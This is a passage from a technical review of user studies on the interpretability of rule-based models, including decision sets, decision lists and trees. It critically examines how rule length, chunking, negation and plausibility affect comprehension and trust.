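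After each answer, participants rated how hard the model was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Going from one chunk to five raised the rating by 0.7 points in the clinical domain and 1.0 in the recipe domain, while going from two lines to ten raised it by 0.4 in both. The ratings match the response times. But Lage and colleagues caution that people on Mechanical Turk earn more per hour if they finish sooner, so they may dislike anything that slows them down.

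### Are chunks really worse than lines?

Lage and colleagues advise designers to pay more attention to length and new concepts than to keeping rules separate. They support this ranking by noting that the effects were consistent across both domains and all three tasks. However, they wrote only one decision set for each combination of levels and used the same logical structures in both domains. If the set with five named chunks was awkward for some other reason, it would have been awkward in every domain and task, however many people took part.

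The ranking also compares separate experiments. Each participant took part in only one, and the researchers ran the six experiments one after another between July and December 2018. They defend this way of recruiting by saying they "do not make direct comparisons between experiments", but ranking chunks above lines is a direct comparison. Differences in how the questions were built could explain much of the 15-second gap, though differences between the groups of participants are unlikely to.

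The researchers designed the task so that participants had to use every chunk to reach the answer and could not skim for the one relevant chunk. Extra lines did not create extra steps in the same way. In the size experiments, each of the alien's features appeared three times whether the set had two lines or ten, so a longer set mainly contained more text that a reader could pass over. The ranking therefore compares the delay from a necessary step with the delay from a line that may be irrelevant. Narayanan and colleagues do not report keeping the number of appearances constant when they varied size, which may be one reason why extra lines slowed readers so much more in 2018. Their estimate also covers only verification questions.

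Named chunks also made the display longer. Every set in the 2019 chunk experiments had four ordinary lines, and each named chunk added another, so a set with five named chunks had nine lines. Going from one named chunk to five would therefore add four or five seconds at the 2019 rate of about one second per line, or 13 to 15 seconds at the 2018 rate. Unnamed chunks added no lines but made the existing ones longer.

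The same calculation helps explain why named chunks slowed people down. Questions had three chunks on average, so naming them added an average of three lines. In 2018, three extra lines added 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the 12 to 15 seconds that naming added. Narayanan and colleagues considered this explanation but thought the effect of naming was too large to come from extra lines alone. In 2019, three extra lines added only about three seconds, so most of the delay of 8 to 13 seconds must have another cause. People may have found it tiring to look up a definition in one line and then return to another.

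The size experiments also give no separate estimate of the effect of adding a condition to an ordinary classification rule, although this is one of the main things that rule-learning algorithms penalise. Most designers measure rule length in conditions, but the researchers varied the length of the recommendations because readers could quickly scan the conditions for relevant words, whereas they had to process the whole recommendation to find the answer. An ordinary classification rule predicts a single class, so it has no equivalent of the extra output terms.

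### Repetition and overlap

Lage and colleagues treat their result on repetition as evidence about the overlap terms in the 2016 objective for decision sets. They equate keeping rules separate with limiting how often features repeat, but the two are different. The two approval rules in the loan set share no features, yet they overlap because an applicant can have both high savings and a high income with no past default. Conversely, the rules "if savings are high, approve" and "if savings are not high and income is not high, refuse" both mention savings but can never apply to the same person.

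Repetition slows the search for the right rule, whereas overlap between rules for different classes can produce ties. Neither Harvard paper describes asking participants to settle a tie, so these experiments don't give designers a reason to stop penalising overlap.

The evidence on repetition is also imprecise. In the clinical domain, the estimate and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 5 seconds for each extra appearance of a feature. In the recipe domain, the interval is about −1.5 to 3 seconds. Both intervals are compatible with no effect and with the slowdown of slightly over two seconds found in 2018. The upper end of the clinical interval is not far below the six seconds that a chunk added.

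### When does a named concept help?

Psychologists have long argued that grouping items into meaningful units makes them easier to remember. Lage and colleagues repeat the standard example, in which the letters CIAFBINSA become easy to remember once the reader recognises CIA, FBI and NSA. This grouping helps because the reader already knows the three agencies, whereas the link between an alien's cough and the word "windy" is new to every reader.

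The names in the Harvard experiments also saved no space, because each chunk appeared only twice in a set. A chunk of two conditions takes up four items when written out twice. With a name, the reader has to read two conditions in the definition plus two mentions of the name, which is still four items. If the chunk appeared four times, the name would reduce eight items to six.

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested an intermediate concept that everyone knows. They define the comprehensibility of a set of rules as people's average accuracy in applying the rules to new material after studying them briefly and without seeing them again. Their rules described family relationships in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under one rule, X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Z and Z is the father of Y. Three more rules cover the other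 combinations of fathers and mothers.

Defining "parent" as a separate concept can make such programs much shorter. "Great-grandparent" needs eight rules with three relationships each without this concept, but only one rule with it, plus two short rules stating that a father is a parent and a mother is a parent. For "grandfather", though, the extra concept increases the number of rules from two to three.

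The researchers tested 78 cognitive science students who had all taken at least one Prolog course. Each student worked through four programs ("grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor"), two with the parent concept and two without, and answered seven questions about each. The concept was labelled "p1" instead of "parent", so students had to recognise it from its definition. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, while others saw meaningless labels.

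The parent concept did not improve scores in general. The only sign of a benefit was with "great-grandparent", the program it shortened most. There it raised scores by about 1.6 points out of seven, but only among students who saw meaningless labels and did not have to name the program until after the questions. This is weak evidence of an effect (p = 0.09).

Familiar words in the rules, such as "father" and "mother", did more to help students understand the programs. Students who could say what a program meant also answered more questions about it correctly. For "ancestor", those who gave a correct name scored 5.8 on average, and those who gave a wrong one scored 3.1. But students asked to name the program before the questions did no better than those asked afterwards. Finding the right name may therefore result from understanding the program rather than cause it, as Muggleton and colleagues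 acknowledge.

Students who took longer tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.38 between time and score. This supports using response time as a sign of difficulty, at least when people differ in how well they understand the material. By contrast, the clinical participants in 2018 became slower and more accurate as the number of chunks rose.

A second experiment tested whether rules from a machine could teach people something they would not have found themselves. Muggleton and colleagues gave 43 students the grandparent problem, presented as an invented chemistry problem. Of the 22 who first tried to find the rules from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 scored an average of 1.8 out of seven on questions about new cases. After they saw the four rules that a learning program had found, their average rose to 5.2.

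Practice may have helped these students, who had already answered similar questions. But the students who saw the rules from the start, without that practice, scored 4.3. So rules can be hard to discover and still fairly easy to apply, even when their words mean nothing to the reader.

### Path length and total size in trees

The Harvard results leave open whether people slow down because a model is large or because a question requires many steps. Trees make it easier to separate the two, because a reader may need only a small part of a large tree to answer a question. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) measured how deep into the tree a reader must go by "question depth", the depth of the deepest leaf needed for the answer.

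The survey had 98 questions about trees that classify animals as mammals, birds, fish and so on. Each tree had 3 to 11 leaves. In the first four tasks, respondents classified an animal, explained which of its features would have to change for it to be classified differently, checked a statement against the tree, and looked for an unusual property of a class, such as being unable to fly among birds. In two further tasks, they rated and compared trees.

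Of the 69 respondents, 52 completed the survey: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and seven other IT specialists. They were not lay participants in the same sense as the people on Mechanical Turk. Some may also have answered from what they already knew about animals, such as that one with hair and milk is a mammal, instead of following the tree. That would make the effects of the tree's structure look smaller.

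Question depth had the clearest effect. In the classification task, the researchers made 18 comparisons in which depth increased while the number of leaves and the number of branches per test stayed the same. Response time rose significantly in 13 of them and rated difficulty in 16. Extra leaves mattered only when the question was not trivial, for example when the answer lay several tests below the root. They had a larger effect in the search for unusual properties, where respondents had to scan most of the tree. That task was also the hardest, with 73% of answers correct compared with 98% for classification. Experts got 89% right and students 64%.

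Negation caused more trouble than any structural property. Respondents took longer to check a negated statement against the tree, found it harder and made more mistakes. Negation may also explain why decision lists, which rely on it, were hard for the students in the 2016 study.

When respondents rated whole trees, total size mattered most. Across 11 trees, the average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. People therefore judged a large tree hard to understand even though it could be quick to use for a single case. These results fit well with Lipton's suggestion that simulatability has two forms, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction.

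Piltaver and colleagues propose measures that take the path into account. The simpler one is

Σ wₗ dₗ,

where dₗ is the depth of leaf *l* and wₗ is a weight that the designer chooses. With every weight set to 1, the loan tree that starts with income scores 12 and the one that starts with savings scores 9. If each weight is the leaf's share of cases, the sum is the average number of tests that a case passes through. A designer can also give more weight to an important class, so that its cases need only short paths.

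With equal weights, this measure correlated at 0.74 with the ratings. A second measure, which adds up the number of branches at each test along every path, reached 0.90, or 0.94 with weights based on the share of cases. Neither did better than counting leaves. But the ratings were of whole trees, so they are a poor test of measures designed to reflect the effort of using a tree for particular cases.

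Participants in the Harvard experiments could probably skip many of the extra lines, just as readers of a tree can skip branches. But a reader has to check every rule in a decision set before assigning a case to the default class. The Harvard papers mention no default class, so their estimate of about one second per extra line may be too low for such cases.

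## Do people find shorter rules more convincing?

Most experiments on rules and trees measure how quickly and accurately people use a model, but a doctor or loan officer who understands a rule perfectly may still not believe it. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) argue that, other things being equal, people may find a longer rule more convincing than a shorter one, so length may affect belief differently from ease of use.

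### Comprehensible, justifiable and plausible

Fürnkranz and colleagues define three terms, each as a comparison between two models:

- A model is more *comprehensible* if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases.
- A model is more *justifiable* if it violates fewer constraints that come from the user's prior knowledge.
- A model is more *plausible* if a user is more likely to accept it as satisfactory or right.

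One of their examples is a model in which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days. Anybody can apply it correctly, but it conflicts with what people know about the weather. Another model predicts that tomorrow's temperature will be roughly the same as today's. It is just as easy to apply and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as an explanation of the weather.

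Some learned rules are likewise justifiable but not plausible. An algorithm that searched for reasons why some cities have a high quality of living produced one rule about cities that had hosted the Summer Olympics, and another about cities where at least one record was made and that have at least 22 companies or organisations. Neither rule contradicts common knowledge, but people in an earlier study rated the Olympic rule highly and the rule about records poorly. Fürnkranz and colleagues acknowledge that the highly rated rules in this example are the shorter ones, which seems to count against their argument. But the rules also differ in subject, so a fair test of length needs many pairs of rules.

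### Why a longer rule might be a better explanation

A *discriminative* rule separates one class from the others with as few conditions as possible. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is discriminative, because a trunk is enough to distinguish an elephant from every other animal. A *characteristic* rule lists what members of a class have in common: elephants are heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk. Learning algorithms usually look for discriminative rules, because further conditions would not make the classification more accurate. But someone who wants to know what elephants are like learns more from the longer description.

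Fürnkranz and colleagues cite two medical studies as evidence that shorter rules are not always more convincing. In 1993, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree because they were too short, and preferred explanations that gave a weight for every feature. In 2003, Gamberger and Lavrač added "supporting factors" to learned rules, which are features that differ strongly between the classes but that the rule does not need. Medical experts found that these features made the rules more plausible.

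Extra conditions can also mislead. In the talk *On the Understandability of Rule Learning*, Fürnkranz (2017) imagined a shop where 80% of all customers buy beer, and the same is true of those who buy nappies. An algorithm that removes unnecessary conditions would delete the nappies condition, leaving a rule that predicts every customer will buy beer. Fürnkranz used the example to show that shortening a rule can change its meaning without changing its statistics. However, the shorter rule describes the customers more accurately, because buying nappies makes no difference to whether they buy beer, and the longer rule seems like a discovery only because it suggests that it does.

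### How the experiments paired long and short rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues collected 2,958 judgments from 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada. They recruited the participants through CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks, and paid seven cents per judgment. In 2,056 of the judgments, people compared two rules that predicted the same class. In the other 902, they judged the relevance of single features or conditions.

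| Domain | What the rules predict | Cases in the data | Rule pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Rate of traffic accidents in a country | 146 | 80 |
| Quality of living | Quality of living in a city | 230 | 36 |
| Movies | Whether a film has good or bad ratings | 2,000 | 32 |
| Mushrooms | Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 8,124 | 10 |

The researchers chose topics that people could understand without special knowledge but could not judge reliably, so participants had to rely on common sense. In every domain except mushrooms, the features came largely from Wikipedia-style categories. For example, one rule predicts a low risk of traffic accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries established in 2006.

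Two algorithms produced the pairs, one of which was Apriori, which also supplied the candidate rules for the 2016 decision sets. The researchers kept rules that had at most five conditions and were right for at least half the cases they covered, and paired rules that correctly classified at least one case in common. Most of these rules were right for every case they covered, except in the movies domain.

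The other algorithm started from a single case and built two rules for it. The ordinary version adds conditions that quickly exclude cases of other classes, which tends to produce short rules. An "inverted" version puts more weight on keeping cases of the right class, and tends to produce longer rules that cover about as many cases. In the mushroom data, for example, the ordinary version found that a foul smell means a mushroom is poisonous. That rule covers 2,160 mushrooms, all poisonous. The inverted version found a rule with five conditions: a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. It covers 2,192 mushrooms, also all poisonous, so the two rules are almost equally good by the usual statistics.

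Participants rated their preference between two rules on a five-point scale, from +2 (strong preference for the first) through 0 (no preference) to −2 (strong preference for the second). To take part, they had to pass a quiz. In some of its questions, the two rules had the same conditions in a different order, so the right answer was no preference.

The instructions explained "plausible" with dictionary phrases such as "seeming reasonable or probable" and "seeming likely to be true". The researchers' own definition is slightly different and concerns whether people accept a rule as an explanation. Someone may think that tomorrow will probably be as warm as today and still not accept this as an explanation of the weather. The experiments therefore test more directly whether people believe a rule than whether they accept it as an explanation.

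### Results in the four domains

The researchers measured the relationship between length and preference with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It takes every two judgments and checks whether the one with the larger difference in length also has the stronger preference for the longer rule. If C is the number of comparisons where the two orders agree and D the number where they disagree, then, leaving ties aside,

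τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

A value of 1 would mean that preference always rises with relative length, −1 that it always falls, and 0 that there is no relationship.

| Domain | Judgments | Participants | τ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 408 | 93 | 0.05 | 0.226 |
| Quality of living | 184 | 41 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Movies | 160 | 40 | −0.01 | 0.837 |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 84 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

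People preferred longer rules for cities and mushrooms, and showed no significant preference for traffic and movies. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.20 would mean that the two orders agree in 60% of comparisons, and a τ of 0.37 that they agree in just under 70%. The paper calls these correlations strong in one place, but its abstract describes a "weak preference", which fits the numbers better.

If every judgment is independent, the p-values for the null results imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.03 to 0.13 for traffic and −0.1 to 0.1 for movies. Intervals this narrow would make a substantial preference for short rules unlikely in either case.

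But the judgments were not independent, because most people gave several and several people judged each pair. The largest effect comes from only ten pairs of mushroom rules, with 25 judgments each. If the short rules in a few of those pairs contained an odd condition, all 25 people would have reacted to it. In one pair, the short rule classes a mushroom as edible if it smells of anise, while the long one describes its gills, stalk, ring and spores. Testing whether the effect holds for mushroom rules in general would require more pairs, since adding participants would only make the estimate for these ten more precise.

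### The Linda problem and the probability of a class

Fürnkranz and colleagues connect the preference for longer rules with a famous experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then had to decide which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. For any two conditions A and B,

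P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Tversky and Kahneman explained the mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, by the representativeness heuristic. People judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles their idea of it, and Linda's description fits a feminist bank teller better than it fits a bank teller. A longer rule might seem more convincing for the same reason. Each extra detail can bring it closer to the reader's idea of a poisonous mushroom or a pleasant city, even though fewer cases fit all the details.

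But a rule makes a different kind of claim from the statements about Linda. "If income is high and there is no past default, the applicant will repay" does not say how many applicants meet both conditions. It concerns the probability of repayment among those who do, P(C | A and B), and this can be higher or lower than P(C | A). Suppose that a bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers:

| Conditions | Borrowers who meet them | Of these, repaid | Share repaid |
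|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| High income, no past default | 250 | 225 | 90% |
| High income, no past default, applied on a Monday | 50 | 44 | 88% |

The number of borrowers falls with each condition, while the share who repaid rises with the second and falls slightly with the third. So a reader who trusts the second rule more than the first is not mistaken.

Someone who reads the rules as strict statements has an even better reason to prefer the longer one. If everyone with a high income repays, then everyone with a high income and no past default repays too. The longer rule must be true whenever the shorter one is, and it may be true even when the shorter one is false. An extra condition after "if" reduces the number of people the claim is about, whereas the extra detail in the Linda problem adds to what is claimed.

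It is hard to say whether the participants were reasoning badly. The rules in most pairs had about the same precision in the data, so the longer one usually had no real advantage. But participants didn't see the precision figures, and it was reasonable to guess that a more specific rule is right more often. In many pairs, such as the one with the smell of anise, the long rule did not contain the conditions of the short one, so neither the law of probability that people broke in the Linda problem nor the argument about strict statements applies.

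### Do people misread "and"?

In "He invited friends and colleagues to the party", a guest could be a friend, a colleague or both. People who read "and" this way in a rule would think that each added condition makes the rule cover more cases, not fewer. The researchers tried to prevent this by stating that a case must fall into all the listed groups "simultaneously", but some participants may have missed the word.

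In a second experiment, the researchers therefore added quiz questions in which one of the two rules contained conditions that could not all be true together. No case could satisfy that rule, so the right answer was to prefer the other. These questions were hard, and the share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms.

| Domain | τ, ordinary quiz | τ, quiz with questions on "and" |
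|---|---|---|
| Quality of living | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Among people who passed the harder quiz, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms. Fürnkranz and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding the word "and" explains part of the preference. They tested whether each correlation differed from zero but did not test whether the two groups differed. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the drop in correlation for cities is larger than chance would usually produce, but the drop for mushrooms could easily be due to chance.

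The harder quiz showed people the correct answers, which could have taught them what "and" means, and it excluded those who failed. The people who remained may have been more careful in general, so a better understanding of "and" may not fully explain the change. Still, the result for cities weakens the case for using such preferences to guide design, because the preference disappeared among the people most likely to have read the rules correctly.

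### Showing how often a rule is right

The third experiment gave participants the figures that had been missing. It used only the movie rules, which differed most in their statistics. One rule was that a film in English has a bad rating. Participants read that 995 films met this condition and that 518 of them (52%) had bad ratings. The longer rule in the pair, which also required a 2010 release, covered 55 films, of which 29 (53%) had bad ratings.

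The paper calls the percentage the rule's *confidence* (its precision) and the amount of data behind the rule its *support*. When participants saw neither figure, their preferences did not correlate with confidence (τ = 0.00). When they saw both, they preferred rules with higher confidence (τ = 0.24, p < 0.001), but their preferences did not correlate significantly with support (τ = −0.08, p = 0.361). The two set-ups differed only in whether participants saw these figures, so showing them very probably caused the change.

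Psychologists call this neglect of support "insensitivity to sample size." In the example, the longer rule's confidence is one percentage point higher, but it is based on only 55 films. Its 95% interval runs from about 40% to 66%, compared with 49% to 55% for the shorter rule, so the one-point difference is no reason to think the longer rule is better.

Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that longer rules tend to have higher confidence and lower support, so an analyst who looks only at confidence will favour them. Length therefore influences belief even among readers who don't prefer detail for its own sake.

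### Relevant, familiar and related conditions

Some conditions don't make a rule more appealing. For a fourth experiment, the researchers asked other participants how relevant they considered individual features and conditions, such as whether an Academy Award contributes to a good rating. They then checked whether people in the first experiment had preferred rules with more relevant conditions.

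For cities, people tended to prefer rules with more relevant conditions. The correlation with preference was 0.29 for the average relevance of a rule's conditions and 0.31 for the relevance of its most relevant condition. For mushrooms, the researchers had relevance ratings for features such as smell or cap shape. Preference rose with the relevance of the most relevant feature (τ = 0.27) but fell slightly with the average (τ = −0.11). Feature relevance had no effect for traffic, where only six people had supplied the ratings.

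A single condition that readers consider important may be enough to make a rule convincing, even if the other conditions are weaker. A longer rule is more likely to contain such a condition, so some of the preference for long mushroom rules may be a preference for relevant features. The experiment did not vary length and relevance separately.

Adding a weak condition can also make a rule less convincing. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a forensic science study in which people who received weak evidence of guilt became less convinced that the accused was guilty. Similarly, adding an applicant's steady job to a loan rule might make it less convincing if the reader infers that the bank had no stronger evidence.

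The researchers also tested whether people prefer conditions they recognise. When asked whether Hong Kong or Chongqing is larger, many people in the West choose Hong Kong because they have heard of it, though Chongqing has about four times as many inhabitants. The researchers estimated familiarity with PageRank, which scores a Wikipedia article by the links that lead to it. They found no significant correlation between PageRank and preference in any of the three domains. PageRank may be a poor measure of what participants had heard of, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of recognition itself.

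In earlier work by Paulheim, people also tended to trust rules whose conditions belonged to the same subject. They would accept that a city has a high quality of living if it is a European capital of culture and home to many book publishers, but found the rule less plausible if airlines replaced the publishers. In a 2014 study, Gabriel, Paulheim and Janssen changed a rule learner to favour conditions with related meanings. It lost little accuracy, because large datasets often allow several ways to make nearly the same split. For instance, an algorithm can separate mainland France from its overseas departments using latitude and longitude or latitude and population. The two rules are equally long, but latitude and longitude make more sense together.

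### Prior knowledge among doctors and students

Medical experts have their own reasons to reject a rule. In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani and colleagues (2001) learned rules from one dataset on dementia screening and another on the risk of intellectual disability. They ran the same learning system with and without *monotonicity constraints*, which stop a rule from using a feature value as evidence for one class when it generally indicates another. Without such a constraint, a rule might treat a good result on a memory test as evidence of dementia because that happened to improve the fit to part of the data.

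On average, experts were more willing to use the rules learned with the constraints, and those rules were at least as accurate. In Fürnkranz and colleagues' terms, the constraints made the rules more plausible by making them more justifiable. The experts were responding to which conditions a rule contained, not how many. Their stated willingness to use a rule is closer to real acceptance than a crowdworker's opinion of a rule about mushrooms, although they were not making decisions about patients.

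Knowledge of the subject may also change how people react to a model's size. In a 2011 study reported by Fürnkranz and colleagues, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare pairs of models, including trees and rule models. The students considered larger models more understandable for a dataset about labour, which they were expected to know something about, but smaller models more understandable for one about contact lenses, which they were expected to know little about. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps and features can help readers who know the subject but burden those who don't.

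With only two datasets, any other difference between them could explain the reversal. The models also came from different algorithms, so size varied along with form. And the explanation fits poorly with the mushroom results, where people without expert knowledge preferred longer rules. However, the two studies measured different things, since a reader can find a rule hard to understand and still believe it. This evidence is easy to mix up. In a 2017 talk, Fürnkranz quoted Allahyari and Lavesson to cast doubt on the usual assumptions about rules, including that shorter ones are easier to understand. But in the sentence he quoted, they report that understandability sometimes falls as models grow, which supports that assumption.

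### One lending model in four forms

People can also disagree about a model when its length stays the same. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, took equations that predict loan default or fraud and rewrote each in simpler forms. The loan equation originally multiplied 42 features, each raised to some power. After removing the weakest, the researchers presented the remaining seven in four ways:

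- the shortened equation, with its exponents;
- a "directional rule", which predicts default when total interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on for all seven features;
- a scorecard, which gives one to five points for each of these conditions and flags a loan with at least 11 points out of 17;
- a tally, which flags a loan when at least six of the seven conditions hold.

They showed these forms, and the corresponding four for fraud, to 36 people and analysed the answers of 34, of whom 14 worked in finance or risk and 20 were AI researchers without that background. For every form, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Participants found all three simplified forms easier to understand than the equation, but the two groups disagreed about which form they would use in practice.

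| Form | Finance and risk | AI researchers | Performance, loans | Performance, fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened equation | 14% | 10% | 0.885 | 0.647 |
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% | 0.642 | 0.639 |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% | 0.329 or 0.300 | 0.333 or 0.291 |

Performance here is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases. Random guessing would score about 0.1 on both datasets. Most of the AI researchers' choices went to forms that predict far worse than the alternatives, but participants did not see the performance figures, and the researchers might have chosen differently if they had.

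The groups are small. The 14 people in the finance group each chose once for loans and once for fraud, so the finance percentages represent 16, 8 and 4 of 28 choices. Lumadjeng and colleagues call the assessment exploratory and note that it measured stated preferences, not use in actual decisions.

The high comprehension scores may also overstate understanding, because the question was easy. A person can know that a high value of some feature raises the predicted risk without being able to work out a prediction. The model behind the directional rule combines seven values into one score, so a few extreme values can outweigh a condition that fails. But the rule looks like an ordinary one, in which all seven conditions must hold, and it doesn't say what counts as "high". A loan officer who applied it as an ordinary rule could answer the comprehension question correctly and still get many loans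 wrong. The finance professionals chose the directional rule most often.

### Is a preference evidence of understanding?

None of these findings shows that people understand longer rules better. In the experiments of Fürnkranz and colleagues, nobody had to apply a rule to a mushroom or a city. Participants could prefer a rule after reading it correctly, misreading "and", or noticing one familiar word. The researchers themselves distinguish comprehensibility, which they measure by mistakes, from plausibility, which they measure by acceptance. Their results are therefore compatible with the finding that extra lines and concepts slow readers down, since a person may need longer to work through a rule with five conditions and still consider it the better explanation.

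The critic's point, that ratings are weak evidence that long rules help, applies equally to ratings that favor short rules. In Piltaver and colleagues' survey, respondents who judged large trees hard to understand could often use them quickly for a single case.

Acceptance still matters, because doctors who consider a rule too short to be credible will not use it, even if it is accurate and they could apply it well. But a designer who adds conditions to win their trust should check that each one improves the rule's predictions. Adding a condition about nappies to the rule about beer would make it longer and perhaps more convincing, but no better at predicting who buys beer.

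## Do counts of rules and conditions measure interpretability?

Experiments with people only partly support designers' usual assumption that a model with few rules or conditions will be easy to understand. Extra lines slowed lay readers down, but extra intermediate concepts slowed them more, and some participants found longer rules more convincing. A count also depends on how the designer defines it, and a model with a low count may still need long explanations for its predictions.

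### Why designers count

The usual psychological argument starts from George Miller's 1956 article *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Miller reviewed experiments in which people could repeat back only about seven items they had just seen or heard. A reader who has to keep several rules in mind might run into the same limit. But Miller's items were chunks, units that a person already treats as one thing. "Smoker with a respiratory illness" could be one item for a lung specialist and two for someone else. His limit also concerns memory, whereas people usually have the rules in front of them.

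Jacob Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in Human Concept Learning* (2000) bears more directly on rule models. Feldman asked people to learn categories of artificial objects from examples. The categories covered 41 logically distinct types, and their difficulty rose in proportion to their Boolean complexity, the length of the shortest formula that picks out the same objects. For instance, "high savings and high income, or high savings and no past default" contains four conditions. "High savings, and either high income or no past default" picks out the same applicants with three, so both rules have a Boolean complexity of three.

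This is good evidence that people learn logically simple categories more easily. But Boolean complexity is a property of the category, not of the text that describes it. The three-condition loan set and the equivalent seven-condition set from the income-first tree have the same Boolean complexity because they approve the same people. Feldman's participants also had to work out each category from examples, while the reader of a rule model already has the formula. His result therefore supports choosing a simple policy more directly than it supports shortening the text of a given policy.

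Counts also give algorithms a quantity to minimise. A search may compare millions of candidate models, too many to test on people. A count can be computed immediately for any model, and each extra rule adds a known amount to it. CORELS relies on this when it discards a rule list because the penalty for its existing rules is already too high.

Lakkaraju and colleagues justify their counts by arguing that fewer rules make it easier to understand all the conditions for a class, and that a rule with too many conditions is no longer naturally readable. Their user study compared decision sets with decision lists, so it did not test either claim.

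### Objections from Pazzani and Freitas

In *Knowledge Discovery from Data?* (2000), Pazzani complained that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only factor that matters. The tree ratings in Piltaver and colleagues' survey and the response times in the Harvard experiments have since provided some evidence that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Studies still have not shown that size is the only factor, and layout, familiar words, negation and the kind of question all affected results in experiments that held the model's size constant.

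In *Comprehensible Classification Models*, Freitas (2014) described the drawbacks of using size as the only criterion. Size depends on a model's syntax and doesn't reflect what its conditions mean. For example, "if income is high and there is no past default, approve" and "if the account number is even and the application arrived on a Tuesday, approve" both have two conditions. Users may also reject a model because it seems too simple, as the medical experts in Kononenko's study did. Freitas recommended monotonicity constraints, like those in Pazzani's later study of dementia screening, as another way to make models acceptable.

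Despite these objections, it is reasonable to choose the model with fewer conditions when two models have the same form and use the same features. The count is much less reliable when the models differ in form or features, as they usually do when a paper compares a new method with other methods.

### The size comparison in the 2016 paper

Lakkaraju and colleagues report that their decision sets have up to 62% fewer rules and 63% shorter rules than the lists produced by competing methods. When they measure the length of a rule in a decision list, they include all the conditions in the rules above it, because a reader has to go through those as well.

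The paper shows a small decision set and a small decision list learned from the same medical records. The figures below come from a recount of those two models and do not appear in the paper. They leave out the default class and the final "else".

| What is counted | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 7 | 6 |
| Different features | 13 | 9 |
| Conditions in the whole model | 18 | 10 |
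| Conditions per rule, counting each rule alone | 2.57 | 1.67 |
| Conditions per rule, adding earlier rules in the list only | 2.57 | 6.67 |
| Conditions per rule, adding higher-ranked rules in the set too | 9.4 to 11.1 | 6.67 |

The decision list is smaller than the decision set on every plain count. But when each rule's length includes the conditions of the rules before it, the list's six rules have lengths of 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and the set is smaller.

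The cumulative count is reasonable for a reader who wants to know exactly which patients get their prediction from a given rule. But the tie-breaker in the experiments also ranked the rules of a decision set, so a rule in the set gives the model's prediction only if no higher-ranked rule for another class also holds. If the cumulative count is applied to the set as well, its rules average between 9.4 and 11.1 conditions, depending on the ranking, and the list again has fewer conditions per rule. This count probably overstates the work of reading the set, because the set's learning method discourages overlap between rules. Still, changing only the way conditions are counted reverses the order of the two models twice.

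The published figures for the full models have a different problem. Under the printed definition, the first rule in a list has a length of at least one, the second at least two, and so on. The average length in a list of *n* rules therefore cannot be below

(n + 1) / 2.

For 32 rules, the minimum is 16.5, so the average of 8.60 that the paper reports for a 32-rule list from CBA is impossible under that definition. Averaging over several training runs would not explain it, because lists that average 32 rules have an average minimum of 16.5. The researchers may have counted CBA's rules one by one, or counted repeated conditions only once. The Bayesian list's average of 8.46 for 11 rules is possible, since its minimum is six.

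The claim of 63% shorter rules matches a comparison between the decision set's 3.17 conditions and CBA's 8.60. The reduction is almost as large against the Bayesian list, but it depends on the cumulative count, since that list's rules are probably shorter than the set's when counted alone. In the abstract, Lakkaraju and colleagues also call decision sets three times smaller than other rule-based models. In their discussion of related work, they call them six times smaller than a decision list trained on the same data. They do not say in either place what they counted.

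In the user study, the decision set was easier than the decision list for students to use when describing classes. The cumulative count correctly predicted this, while a plain count would probably have favored the list.

### Short rules that need long explanations

A decision set might have three rules for approval, "*a* and *b*", "*c* and *d*", and "*e* and *f*", with refusal as the default class. If an applicant satisfies the first rule, its two conditions fully explain her approval. Fully explaining a refusal takes one failed condition from each rule, because every rule must fail. For example, the applicant may lack *a*, *c* and *e*. With 12 such rules, the explanation would need 12 failed conditions.

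A complete explanation of a default prediction can be shorter if the model has fewer rules or its rules share conditions. If all 12 rules required a steady job, not having a steady job would fully explain a refusal. Shortening the rules would not help, because the explanation must still cover why each rule failed, even a rule with a single condition. The nine-rule model that Antony and colleagues learned from the Adult dataset left most people to the default class, and a complete reason for one of those predictions could have up to nine parts.

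A rule can also contain a condition that makes no difference to the decision. Suppose a bank has two rules for approving loans, "high income and owns a home" and "high income and does not own a home." If the bank gives a homeowner the first rule as its reason for approving her, she may conclude that selling her home would put the loan at risk, even though her income alone is enough.

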